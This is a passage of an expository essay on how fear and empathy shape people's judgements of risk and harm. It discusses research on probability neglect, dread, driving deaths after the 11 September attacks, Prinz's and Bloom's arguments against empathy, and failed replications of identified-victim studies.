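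The students who backed out probably had no more reason to expect embarrassment on the day than a week earlier, but the joke was now a few minutes away. Laboratory studies show the same pattern. When Alan Monat told people that they would get an electric shock in one, three or twelve minutes, those with the shortest wait had the fastest heart rates and reported the most anxiety. Loewenstein and colleagues consider this useful, since an animal that was as afraid of distant threats as of immediate ones wouldn't survive long. But if they are right, strong fear may mean that someone has to act soon rather than that the danger is great. A twenty-year-old smoker may be in more danger from lung cancer than from a dog barking at him, yet be frightened only by the dog.

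### Fear and probability

Other researchers threatened people with shocks of varying strength and probability. People sweated more and their hearts beat faster when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear depends on mental images, and that people imagine a shock the same way whether its probability is 5% or 50%.

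Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argue that this affects what people will pay for safety. They asked people for the most they would pay to avoid either a short, painful shock or a loss of $20:

| Harm | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, then avoiding a 1% chance should be worth proportionally less, about 10 cents. People offered about $7, seventy times as much. To avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, they offered about $1, which is also too much but only five times the expected loss of 20 cents.

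The evidence for this effect is weaker than its fame suggests. In a companion study, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% preferred the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did, as expected if probability matters less for exciting prizes. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this study with 7,218 people. It found that 51% preferred the kiss when the prize was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. It did not repeat the shock study, and FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the paper.

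The original shock study also has a design flaw, because a shock and a $20 loss may differ in how bad they are as well as in how much feeling they arouse. A later experiment by Thorsten Pachur and others dealt with this by first asking Swiss students what they would pay to avoid side effects such as memory loss or diarrhoea, then using each student's own prices to construct that student's choices. Makani and colleagues (2024) list this experiment among several laboratory studies in which people made worse decisions when the outcomes aroused strong feelings, so the general idea does not depend on the kiss experiment.

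The law professor Cass Sunstein argues that when people have strong feelings about a bad outcome, they attend to the outcome and hardly consider how unlikely it is, a tendency he calls "probability neglect". In a small experiment, he asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk. A tenfold difference in the risk had less effect on their answers when he described the cancer in gruesome terms. Sunstein worries that governments respond to such fears by spending heavily on tiny risks while neglecting larger ones.

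People will also pay a lot to eliminate a risk entirely. When Kip Viscusi and Wesley Magat asked people how much they would pay for a safer insect spray, they offered considerably more to reduce the risk of poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5, although the second change would prevent twice as many poisonings. This may be reasonable, because worry is unpleasant and a family that never has to think about the spray again gains peace of mind as well as safety. But their relief is a poor measure of how much danger they have escaped.

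### Vividness and dread

People seem to fear a harm more when they can picture it. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from "all possible causes". The second policy also covers terrorist acts, so it can't be worth less. Presumably people pictured a frightening scene when they read "terrorist acts" but nothing in particular when they read "all possible causes".

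From the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate dozens of hazards on various scales. Many of the ratings were correlated. Hazards that people dreaded also tended to be ones they thought were uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Researchers call this cluster of ratings the dread factor. Hazards that seemed new also tended to seem poorly understood, invisible and slow to do harm, and these ratings formed a separate cluster.

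In an early comparison, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, and the League members ranked them 22nd. The League members estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list, but they feared an exceptionally bad year. So they disagreed with the experts partly about how likely a disaster was, and partly, perhaps, about what should count as risk.

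### Fear and anger

Anger is as unpleasant as fear, but it may have the opposite effect on how people see danger. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, reasoned that frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, while angry people feel certain and in control. They found that fearful people were pessimistic about risks and avoided them, while angry people were optimistic and took them. They found the same pattern when they made people afraid or angry in an experiment. Lu, Xie and Zhang (2013), in *Focusing on Appraisals*, report that fear made driving seem riskier and anger made it seem less risky.

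In a replication, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) asked 780 Americans how fearful, angry and happy they generally were and how likely various good and bad events were to happen to them. Angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall (a correlation of −0.15). But fearful people are often angry too, and among people who were equally fearful and equally happy, the angrier ones were more optimistic, as the theory predicts.

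That optimism came from expecting more good events. Lu and colleagues found that both angry and fearful people were more pessimistic than others about bad events. The theory therefore failed for estimates of how likely a harm is, which matter most here. Anger was associated with a preference for gambles, while fear made no clear difference. The replication didn't include the experiment in which Lerner and Keltner aroused the emotions, so it is better evidence about people's usual tendencies than about someone who has just lost his temper.

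### Dangers that frighten nobody

Some dangers arouse very little fear. Monkeys raised in cages aren't afraid of snakes at first, but they quickly become afraid after seeing another monkey react with terror to one. When experimenters showed them a film in which a monkey seemed terrified of a flower, they didn't learn to fear flowers. Loewenstein and colleagues think people are also quicker to fear some things, such as snakes, spiders and heights, than others. They suggest that this is why cars, cigarettes and hamburgers cause so little alarm, even among people who know the dangers.

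Although floods are a familiar danger, insurers have trouble selling cover against them even when the government pays much of the premium. People are far more likely to buy it if they have been through a flood or know somebody who has. This is true even among people who think a flood equally likely, so experience seems to make a flood something they can worry about, beyond any effect on their estimates of the risk.

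People cannot see or smell radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer. The cancer takes decades to develop, and doctors cannot tell which patients would have stayed healthy in another house, so the harm shows up only in statistics. A person will feel equally calm in a basement full of radon and in one with hardly any, so that calm is no evidence of safety (its likelihood ratio is 1), and the person needs a test kit to measure the radon.

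### Driving after 11 September

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Driving the same distance is far more dangerous, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some of these people drove instead and died on the road. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on that scale would have had to happen about once a month for flying to be as risky as driving.

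In a 2004 paper, Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month of 2001 with the average for that month over the previous five years. Through August, the numbers were close to average. From October to December, there were more fatal crashes than usual, and people also drove more. He estimated that about 350 extra people died in those three months, more than the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four planes hijacked on September 11. In a later paper, he extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

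These figures assume that, without the attacks, the number of crashes would have stayed close to the average of earlier years. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon allowed for weather, trends over time and other factors, and reached a still higher estimate of over 2,000 deaths. Jenny Su and colleagues disputed the explanation. They found that deaths had risen mainly in the north-east of the country, where police had also caught more people driving under the influence of drink or drugs. Perhaps stress made people who lived near the attacks drive badly. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer later replied with figures for each state. Deaths had risen more where driving had increased more, and driving had increased most where there were plenty of roads and cars.

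None of these studies included a survey of people's reasons for driving. Airlines had cut flights and security checks took longer, so some travellers probably switched to driving because flying had become a nuisance. Avoiding planes probably caused extra deaths, but nobody knows how many of them were due to fear.

Fear of flying was not absurd on 12 September 2001, when nobody knew whether more hijackers were waiting. It gave a traveller reason to think that flying had become more dangerous than before, but it was a mistake to conclude that flying had become more dangerous than driving. She could easily picture a hijacking, and felt little about the motorway because she had driven on it hundreds of times. As with other aversions, once she stopped flying she had no safe flights to learn from.

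### What dread might get right

The philosopher Sabine Roeser thinks it is too narrow to judge fear only by how well it matches expected harm. She argues that whether a risk is acceptable is a moral question, which people can't answer just by counting expected deaths. It also matters whether the people at risk agreed to it, whether they get any of the benefits and whether there was a safer alternative. Roeser thinks that emotions such as fear, sympathy and indignation help people notice these moral considerations. She accepts that emotions can mislead, but she wants people to examine them, partly with the help of other emotions, instead of leaving the decision to those who only count deaths.

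Suppose two factories each cause one death a year. In one, the victims are well-paid workers who know the risk and chose the job. In the other, they are children who live downwind, and the company never consulted their parents. Most people would object much more to the second factory, even knowing that both cause the same number of deaths.

Potential for catastrophe is more controversial. On one view, a thousand deaths are equally bad whether they happen in one accident or a thousand. But a count of deaths would leave out other harms. An accident that kills a thousand people in one town may also destroy the town, leaving nobody to look after the survivors or carry on what the dead had been doing.

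Some evidence suggests that people respond to more than expected harm. Loewenstein and colleagues cite work by David Holtgrave and Elke Weber, who tried to predict how risky people would judge various hazards to be. A model that included ratings from the dread factor did better than one that used only probabilities and outcomes. But the ratings improved predictions for financial investments as well as for dangers to health, so this does not show that the extra element was moral. The ratings may also be an effect of people's feelings, which is the reverse of what Roeser needs. A woman's hatred of nuclear power may lead her to say that it is forced on her and could kill thousands, much as the affect heuristic would predict.

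An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying whether people had agreed to a risk while keeping the expected deaths the same. An individual can try something similar in her imagination. If she is afraid of a planned waste site, she can ask how she would feel if the town had voted for it and it were just as likely to leak. If most of the fear goes away, it was probably a response to how the decision was made. The fear then gives her some reason to think the decision was unfair, but little reason to think the site will make anyone ill.

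Roeser's defence explains the League members' rankings well. A nuclear accident could harm people who never agreed to have a reactor nearby, and nuclear waste will endanger people not yet born, whereas a patient usually agrees to an X-ray and benefits from it herself. The defence may also explain part of the public alarm over food containing chemical residues that experts consider harmless, since shoppers often can't tell what they are eating.

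It doesn't explain why anyone would pay more for insurance against terrorism than for insurance against everything, or $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock. Nor does it explain why traffic causes so little dread, even though cars kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and many of the victims are children. It only partly explains the driving after the attacks. Someone might reasonably think it worse to be murdered than to die in a crash, and accept a slightly greater risk of death to avoid it. But she would have to think it far worse to justify a long drive, which would also put her children at greater risk if they were in the car.

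## Empathy as information about harm

People can learn of someone's suffering by hearing it described or by coming to feel some of it themselves. Suppose a woman's brother mentions on the phone that his colleagues never ask him to join them for lunch. She knows the facts, but may think them a minor nuisance. Then she sits with him in his work canteen while his colleagues ignore him, and she feels some of his humiliation. This feeling is emotional empathy. She might learn from it that he is suffering, though he had made light of it, and how bad it is for him. She might also come to see that it matters. Asking him would let her check whether he is suffering and roughly how much, but not whether it matters.

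### Hume's sympathy and Smith's

Hume and Smith both thought that people share each other's feelings, but they explained it differently. Hume explained it by association. People learn from experience which feelings go with which causes and which outward signs. When the woman hears her brother's voice crack, her mind passes from the sound to the feeling behind it, and her idea of his humiliation becomes so lively that she feels humiliated herself. Her mind can also pass from causes to effects, so she may feel a pang when the others leave for lunch without him, before he has reacted.

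Smith thought empathy comes from imagination. Even if our brother is "upon the rack", he wrote, our senses will never tell us what he suffers. We can only imagine ourselves in his place and feel a little of what we would feel there.

Hume's kind of sympathy goes wrong when the signs of a feeling are misleading. If the brother hides his unhappiness by joking about his lunches, his sister may catch his apparent good cheer. Even a correctly shared feeling can be a bad guide to how someone is doing. Prinz (2011) gives the example in *Against Empathy* of a drug addict who is euphoric after another dose. An observer who shares her joy is right about her mood but doesn't learn from it that the drug is harming her.

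With Smith's kind of sympathy, the observer may be horrified for the addict however happy she looks. But this sympathy misleads the observer when the other person is different from them. A sociable woman may feel pain for her brother, who eats alone every day, because she would be miserable in his place. If he is glad of an hour with a book, she is feeling a pain that he doesn't have.

Both kinds draw on the observer's own past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie de Grouchy, who published an account of sympathy in 1798, thought that privileged people who had not been through the "school of pain and adversity" would lack compassion.

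People do seem to use something like Smith's method. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which people read about three hikers who went without food for several days in Alaska. When asked to imagine what the hikers felt, 79% mentioned picturing themselves in the same situation. In another study, 139 students read about either a man with testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died during birth. Both men and women said they had mentally traded places with the person, even when the same thing could never happen to them. About half could list a similar experience of their own, such as a serious flu or anger at a professor over an unfair grade. Students who judge what cancer is like from their experience of flu will probably get it wrong.

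### Whether sharing a feeling helps in reading it

To measure empathic accuracy, psychologists film someone describing an emotional event. The speaker then watches the film and rates how strong their emotion was from moment to moment. Viewers also rate the speaker's emotion, and the researchers correlate the two sets of ratings.

Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking emotions in the brain*, showed 34 people two happy clips, two sad ones and some neutral ones. On the emotional clips, viewers' ratings of the speaker's emotion matched the speaker's own ratings well, with an average correlation of 0.75. The emotion viewers said they had felt most strongly matched the speaker's 73% of the time. Among the 20 viewers who shared the speaker's emotion in some clips but not in others, the average correlation was about 0.80 when they shared it and 0.79 when they didn't. With so few people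 and clips, the study could have missed a modest benefit from sharing the emotion, and naming one emotion at the end of a clip is a crude measure of sharing. But viewers who said they often try to see things from others' point of view were more accurate, which suggests that accuracy depended mostly on cognitive empathy.

One theory is that people copy each other's facial expressions without noticing, and that this helps them feel and recognise each other's emotions. *Facial mimicry, empathy, and emotion recognition* (Holland, O'Connell and Dziobek, 2020) combined 162 results from 28 studies. People who copied expressions more strongly scored slightly higher on measures of empathy, but they were not significantly better at recognising emotions.

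There is some evidence on the other side. In *The Association Between Emotional Expressions and Empathic Accuracy* (Lin, Simon and Gutsell, 2024), 27 pairs of people took turns describing a good and a bad experience while their partner listened in silence. Listeners whose faces showed more emotion were better at judging when the speaker's feelings had changed. This may have been because they shared those feelings, or because people who follow a story closely both react to it more and understand it better. Listeners who described themselves as prone to catching other people's emotions were no more accurate than the rest.

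Telling people to put themselves in another person's place may not help them understand that person. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which some participants were given this instruction before they judged emotions from faces, tried to spot lies or predicted what their spouses would like. They relied less on their own point of view, but overall they were slightly less accurate than participants who weren't given the instruction, and sometimes more confident. Of 336 people asked to predict the results of such experiments, 68% expected the instruction to improve accuracy. In the last experiment, talking to the other person did improve it.

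Relying less on one's own point of view helps only when the other person's is different, and married couples, for example, tend to agree about a lot. Participants who got no instruction may also have already been imagining themselves in the other's place. So the experiments show that extra effort to do this adds little, but imagination may still be useful. Still, the woman would probably learn more about her brother's lunches by asking him than by picturing them.

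### Pain one is not feeling

A correlation measures whether a viewer's ratings rise and fall with another person's feeling, not whether they match its strength. A viewer who rated every moment two points too low would still get a perfect score. So people could do well on these tests and still badly underestimate how much others suffer.

Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes five experiments on how people judge social pain, by Loran Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald. Participants played a computer game in which they tossed a ball with what they thought were two other people. The computer controlled the other players, and they threw the ball to some participants a third of the time and to others only a tenth of the time. Afterwards, the participants rated how unpleasant various events would be. Those who rarely got the ball rated not being invited to a party and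 being turned down for a date as more unpleasant than the other participants did. They rated events involving fear, anger or disappointment much the same as everyone else. In a second experiment, the researchers upset some participants by telling them that the game was an intelligence test and that they had done badly. These people did not rate exclusion as any worse, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the effect.

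In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren and other colleagues found something similar for physical pain. People who were feeling a mild version of the pain that an interrogation method causes were more likely to call that method torture. This could mean that people in pain overestimate how much the method hurts, that comfortable people underestimate it, or both.

Two of the ball-game experiments help to settle this, because they compared people's estimates of how much exclusion hurt with what the excluded players said. In one, a second participant watched the game. Observers who thought they were on a different team from the excluded player underestimated the pain, while those who thought they were on the same team did not. In the other, players rated their mood straight after the game and tried to remember it a week later. Those who had got their share of the ball remembered accurately,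 but the excluded players remembered feeling better than they had said at the time. People apparently underestimate the pain of exclusion when they aren't feeling it, even when they are remembering their own.

Van Boven and colleagues think this explains many mistakes about other people. People predict how they would react, then adjust for how the other person differs from them. But they underestimate how much an emotion would change them, as did the students who agreed to tell a joke in front of their class and then backed out. So they adjust from a prediction that is already too calm. The woman, for example, may decide that she would just bring a sandwich if she were in her brother's place.

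Her lack of concern is therefore weak evidence that he is all right, because she would probably feel much the same if he were miserable. The result for teammates also suggests that a shared feeling could improve her estimate of how bad things are, even if it doesn't help her notice when they get better or worse. However, the teammates may have given higher ratings because they resented the treatment of their own side, not because they shared the player's feeling.

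In the last experiment, middle-school teachers played the game and then read about a boy, Roger, who bullied a girl, Anna. The teachers whom the other players had excluded thought that Anna suffered more, and wanted the school to give her more support and punish Roger more severely. They had learned nothing about Anna from the game, so in one sense their feeling was incidental. It could still have made their judgements more accurate by reminding them what exclusion is like, but nobody can check this because Anna is fictional. Even if the teachers estimated her pain perfectly, they could not tell from it how much punishment Roger deserved.

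### Prinz's case against empathy

Prinz argues that moral judgement doesn't need empathy, but he is still a sentimentalist. He thinks that disapproving of something consists in feeling anger, disgust, guilt or a similar emotion about it.

He first denies that empathy is a component of disapproval. Someone who hears about a robbery may share the victim's despair, but she feels anger towards the robber. Sometimes there is no feeling to share. The victim of a skilled pickpocket may not notice the theft, and a sniper's victim may die without knowing what happened.

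Prinz also denies that empathy has to come before disapproval and cause it. When somebody robs me, I am outraged without empathising with myself. People may condemn an act, such as tax evasion, without picturing anyone who suffers from it. They condemn graffiti in a public park even if the neighbours love it. Genocide has too many victims for anyone to feel what each of them felt, but people have no trouble judging that it is wrong.

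Prinz thinks that punishment could teach children right from wrong even if they lacked empathy. A girl who hits another child may feel frightened when her parents shout at her and ashamed when they send her to her room. She also copies their outrage. She can come to feel bad about hitting without ever thinking about the child she hit.

Finally, Prinz argues that empathy is an unreliable guide. He admits that it sometimes reveals a wrong that people would otherwise miss, as when someone sees that his careless remark has hurt a friend. But the friend could tell him so. Sharing her distress may make him defensive, and it doesn't prove that he did wrong. She may be offended because her own values are bad. People also empathise less with strangers, people unlike themselves and large groups. Prinz would rather people measured the harm, and he prefers concern to shared feeling.

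Kauppinen agrees with Prinz that empathy doesn't cause every moral judgement and that moral judgements don't consist of it. But he distinguishes these claims from the claim that empathy helps to explain why people have the moral rules they do. A child who repeatedly shares the hurt of people who have been cheated may come to disapprove of cheating in general. Later she can condemn a cheat without picturing a victim, as Prinz describes. Prinz's account of punishment doesn't explain why parents punish hitting in the first place. Empathy could be the reason, though Kauppinen acknowledges rival explanations, including innate moral dispositions.

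### Evidence of harm without necessity

Empathy could still be evidence of harm even if Prinz is right that people can make moral judgements without it. Similarly, a smoke alarm going off is evidence of a fire, even though people can discover fires without an alarm and it won't detect a flood.

If there are victimless wrongs, people can't conclude that an act is permissible just because they feel no distress on anyone's behalf. But such wrongs don't show that empathy misses harm, because if the graffiti upset nobody, an observer who feels no distress has read the neighbours correctly. Genocide is a more serious problem for empathy as a guide to harm, because the harm is enormous and observers feel far less distress than would match it.

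Empathy can also be evidence of a harm that people could learn about in another way, but the evidence may be redundant. If the woman feels a pang only because she saw her brother's face fall, the pang adds nothing to what she saw. It is useful if it responds to details she hadn't consciously noticed, or if it corrects her tendency to underestimate his pain.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, defend empathy mainly as a way of getting people to care. They point out that someone who only hears that another person is suffering may not be moved to help. They use "empathy" to mean vividly imagining another's feeling without actually having it. When a man hits his thumb with a hammer, an onlooker can imagine the pain without her own thumb hurting. People can imagine feelings at will, so reason can guide their empathy. A smoker can make himself imagine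 the lung cancer he may have in thirty years, knowing that it would be as real as a pain today. Someone repelled by a dirty or deformed stranger can realise that the stranger's appearance doesn't make his suffering matter less, and then try to imagine it.

Persson and Savulescu also doubt that Prinz can replace empathy with outrage at types of action. Parents can teach children to feel outrage at people who work on Sundays. To explain why working on Sundays isn't wrong, we have to point out that it doesn't harm anyone or treat anyone unjustly. They also argue that people who have never empathised with victims are unlikely to feel much outrage when somebody harms another person.

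This is a better argument for empathy as a motive than as a source of information. In the case of the stranger, the observer has already concluded by reasoning that his suffering matters as much as anyone's, and empathy helps her care as much as she thinks she should. The experiments by Eyal and colleagues also suggest that she won't learn much about him just by imagining his life. She might get a better sense of how bad it is, but Persson and Savulescu accept that feelings people imagine on purpose are usually less vivid than those that arise unprompted.

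## How empathy misjudges who matters and how much

A woman who watches her brother eat alone in a canteen may be right about how unhappy he is. But there may be an even unhappier stranger at the next table for whom she feels nothing. Her empathy would then be accurate about her brother but wouldn't help her decide which man needs company more.

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks such mistakes are common enough that people would make better moral decisions without emotional empathy. In a 2016 talk about his book *Against Empathy*, which shares its title with Prinz's paper, he compared empathy to a spotlight. People are more likely to help whoever it falls on, but it tends to fall on those who are close or similar to them. It also focuses on individuals, so it is insensitive to how many people are affected. And it can make people violent towards whoever hurt the person they are empathising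 with. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Bloom doesn't object to cognitive empathy, though he points out that con men and torturers have it. He wants people to rely on compassion instead of emotional empathy.

Unequal feeling isn't always a mistake. Most people think they owe more to a brother than to a stranger, and the woman's stronger feeling for her brother may reflect that. But she would be wrong to take that feeling's strength as a sign that he is suffering more. Other inequalities are harder to defend. According to Bloom, people empathise more with attractive people than with ugly ones, and hardly anyone would say that an ugly person's pain matters less.

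### A child on a waiting list

Bloom illustrates how empathy can lead to unfairness with an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. The participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a waiting list for a treatment that would relieve her pain but not save her, and the children ahead of her had waited longer or needed it more. The researchers told some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All of them could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, at the expense of the children ahead of her. Seventy-three percent of those who had imagined her feelings moved her, compared with 33 percent of those who had stayed objective.

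Masterson (2020) reports in *Against Bloom* that Bloom has also used this experiment to argue that empathy ignores numbers. The experiment doesn't show that, because moving Sheri up the list changes which children get help first, not how many get it. But it is good evidence that empathy is partial. The participants had been told to imagine Sheri's feelings and knew the other children at most as names on a list. They would have felt just as sorry for her if the children ahead of her had been in less pain than she was, so their pity was evidence that she was suffering but not that she should go first.

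Empathy may not have changed what the participants believed was right. In another experiment in the same article, people assigned two others to tasks, and those who felt empathy for one of the two often favoured that person. Yet they agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral than impartiality. Empathy seems to have led them to act against their moral judgement without altering it. If the same is true of the people who moved Sheri, that experiment shows that empathy is a dangerous motive but provides less evidence about whether it distorts moral belief.

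Empathy doesn't always have even this effect on behaviour. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, people who divided money with someone else usually shared it about equally. After seeing the other person suffering, they gave away more than 70% of it. In another experiment, 476 people decided whether to split €10 evenly with a stranger or keep €8. Asking them to take the stranger's perspective made them feel more empathy but didn't make them more generous. The first experiment showed people pictures of suffering, which may have aroused a stronger feeling than an instruction could.

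### Whose pain people feel

Bloom describes a brain-imaging study in which male football fans watched another man get an electric shock. If they thought he supported their own team, some of the brain areas that respond to one's own pain became active. If they thought he supported a rival team, this response was weaker, and areas associated with pleasure became active.

The study is striking but very small. *The functional brain networks of intergroup empathy bias* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2025) combines it with 18 others and lists its sample as 16 men. None of the 19 studies had more than 40 participants in a group. Most compared participants' responses to the pain of people of their own race and of another race. *A Meta-Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies on In-Group and Out-Group Categorization* covers 30 studies of empathy with 880 people in total. It found 23 brain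 clusters where responses to members of one's own group tended to be stronger.

These analyses combine the locations at which studies found a difference. They can show that the differences tend to occur in the same places, but not how big they are, and they leave out studies that found no difference, because those have no location to include. A weaker response in a region that reacts to pain doesn't prove that someone shares less of the pain, because the same regions respond to many other things and people may pay less attention to a stranger.

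Self-reported empathy suggests a smaller gap, at least for race. Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025), in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, asked black and white Americans to read about a man living in poverty, whose name suggested his race. He was of a different race from the reader in one experiment and of the same race in another. On average across all participants, readers rated their empathy at 5.4 out of 7 for a man of a different race and 5.5 for a man of their own. Out of a £1 bonus, they gave 42 pence and 46 pence respectively to a charity that helps people like him. The researchers did not design these separate experiments to measure the gap, and people may be unwilling to admit to racial bias. Still, the figures don't suggest that Americans are indifferent to poverty among people of another race.

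People also don't always draw the line between their own group and others in the same place. When psychologists assign participants to a new group by telling them, for example, that they belong with those who overestimate the number of dots on a screen, the participants start to favour that group. *(Not) part of the team*, a study from South Africa, cites some evidence that membership of a mixed-race team can override race in people's brain responses, but also cites evidence against this.

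An emotion that has nothing to do with how much someone is hurt can widen the gap in empathy between in-group and out-group. In *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain*, frightening pictures of animals reduced Chinese participants' empathy for the pain of people of another race. A second experiment showed the same effect on empathy for pupils of another school.

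None of this shows whether people feel too much for their own side or too little for the other. The ball-game experiment is more informative, because the excluded players rated their own hurt, and only observers who thought they were on a different team from the players underestimated it. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that partiality distorts judgement most when people feel little. The woman in the canteen shouldn't conclude from her calm that the man at the next table is all right.

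### Pity for victims and anger at aggressors

Politicians who want a war often tell stories about victims. Bloom mentions the accounts of atrocities by Saddam Hussein's sons that circulated before the invasion of Iraq. He also mentions a book against immigration that dwells on rapes by immigrants. Readers feel for the victims and become angry with the people they hold responsible, including many who have done nothing. Bloom claims that empathy with a particular victim makes people want to hurt someone on that victim's behalf, but he thinks that how empathic people are in general doesn't predict how aggressive they are.

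He and his colleagues tested this by telling people about an invented atrocity in Egypt or Kenya, in which kidnappers tortured and killed journalists. They asked what the American government should do, with options ranging from doing nothing to a ground invasion. The more empathic participants favoured more aggressive responses. But the researchers measured people's empathy and did not change it, so the two may be correlated for some other reason.

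Camara, Sel and Hanel (2025), in *When empathy leads to aggression*, looked more closely at the link between pity and punishment. They showed 110 people, mostly students, short picture sequences in which one person hurt another on purpose or by accident. Participants rated how sorry they felt for the victim, how mean the perpetrator was and how harshly they would punish the perpetrator. A second study repeated this with 310 people. In both studies, people who felt sorrier for victims of deliberate harm wanted harsher punishment. The association was strong, with standardised coefficients of 0.70 and 0.61 (1 would be a perfect match). Ratings of meanness accounted for much of this association, as people who felt sorrier for the victim also thought worse of the perpetrator.

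This fits Bloom's claim, but the moral judgement could also have come before the empathy. Someone who sees a shove as vicious will think the person who did it is mean, want a harsher punishment and feel sorrier for the victim. Participants also had to interpret scenes that lasted less than two seconds and hid the characters' faces. In the second study, they correctly identified accidents only 55.5% of the time, so some of those who wanted to punish an accident probably thought it was deliberate.

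Camara and colleagues asked people how sorry they felt, which is closer to compassion than to shared pain. If their result counts against empathy, it also counts against the compassion Bloom wants to replace it with. They report that callous people, who felt less concern for victims, favoured harsher punishment overall, so getting rid of pity would not necessarily make anyone more lenient.

People who condemn an act more strongly don't always want harsher punishment for it. *When the killing has been done* asked people to judge characters who had killed someone in a moral dilemma. More empathic people had stronger negative feelings about the killers and found the killings less acceptable, but they didn't want more severe punishments.

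Even if empathy clearly made people punish more harshly, that would not show that it had misled them. A person who imagines what a victim went through may realise that the crime was worse than she had thought, and a harsher sentence may then be right. But she is mistaken if she wants to punish an innocent group or supports a response that will create more victims. Bloom cites the case of Willie Horton, a prisoner in Massachusetts who committed rape and assault while on temporary release. The state ended the release programme, although Bloom says that analyses at the time suggested it was preventing crimes. People could picture what Horton had done to his victims, but they could not picture those whom the programme had saved from attack by other prisoners, because nobody could know who they were.

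### One victim and many

Bloom thinks the same problem explains why people neglect large disasters. He cites Paul Slovic's finding that American television networks gave 18 times as much coverage to Natalee Holloway, a young woman who disappeared in Aruba in 2005, as to the mass killing in Darfur. This is weak evidence about empathy, because editors also choose stories for being new, easy to film or about their own country.

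Two psychological effects are easily confused here. Scope insensitivity is when people's concern hardly grows as the number of victims grows. The identified-victim effect is when people do more for a particular person, with a name or a face, than for unknown people with the same need. The economist Thomas Schelling described this second effect in 1968. In a well-known case from 1987, strangers sent large sums of money to the family of Jessica McClure, a toddler who had fallen into a well in Texas, while millions of children elsewhere were dying of hunger and disease.

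The best-known experiments are by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007). They paid people $5 for filling in a survey, then let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others read statistics about hunger, including a food shortage affecting more than three million children in Malawi. In one of the experiments, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia and $1.14 after reading the statistics. Those who read both gave $1.43, so learning that millions of others were hungry apparently made people less generous. Telling participants beforehand that people give more to identifiable victims than to statistical ones reduced donations to Rokia and left donations to the statistical victims about the same.

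These results suggest that people feel sympathy for an identifiable individual and that numbers weaken it. They became a standard example in books on charity and moral psychology, but later evidence supports them much less.

Researchers who pooled 41 comparisons from 13 articles found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification would account for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The correlation was 0.10 for a single identified victim and −0.09 for an identified group. Some of the pooled studies were very large and found almost no correlation. In the largest, with 12,802 people, it was 0.004.

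The researchers who pooled the studies saw little sign of publication bias, but Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with other methods and found some. After adjusting for it, they put the average correlation at 0.002, which is practically zero. They also ran their own version of the 2007 study, *Sympathy and callousness*. Whether the victim was identifiable explained none of the variation in donations, to three decimal places. FORRT's entry on the 2007 paper lists this as the only replication and records it as a failure.

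Another team repeated a classic experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov. In the original, 120 people read about either one sick child or eight sick children who needed an expensive drug. Some also learned the children's names and ages and saw their pictures. Kogut and Ritov found that these details mattered for a single child but not for a group. The new version had 2,003 American participants, or 1,835 after exclusions. They imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details, alone or in combination, made a detectable difference to the amount or to the participants' distress and sympathy.

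### What survives the failed replications

We can no longer safely say that people generally give more to one named child than to many anonymous ones. An appeal with a photograph may still work better in some settings, and the 41 mixed results could include a few real effects. But putting a name on a leaflet probably won't increase a charity's donations by much.

Bloom's claim about numbers has held up better than the experiments he would cite for it. The replication of Kogut and Ritov did not find a preference for a single victim, but it also found that people felt no more distress and offered no more money when eight children needed a drug than when one did. The campaign had to raise $500,000 in either case, so each life cost $500,000 to save when there was one child and $62,500 when there were eight.

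Part of this may be due to how researchers measure feelings. A reader who has just learned that a child is dying may choose six or seven on a seven-point scale, which leaves little room to report a stronger feeling. She may also decide on a donation by asking what she can spare, which doesn't depend on the number of children. Most people would presumably save the eight if they had to choose between the two groups directly, so they can take numbers into account even when their feelings don't reflect them.

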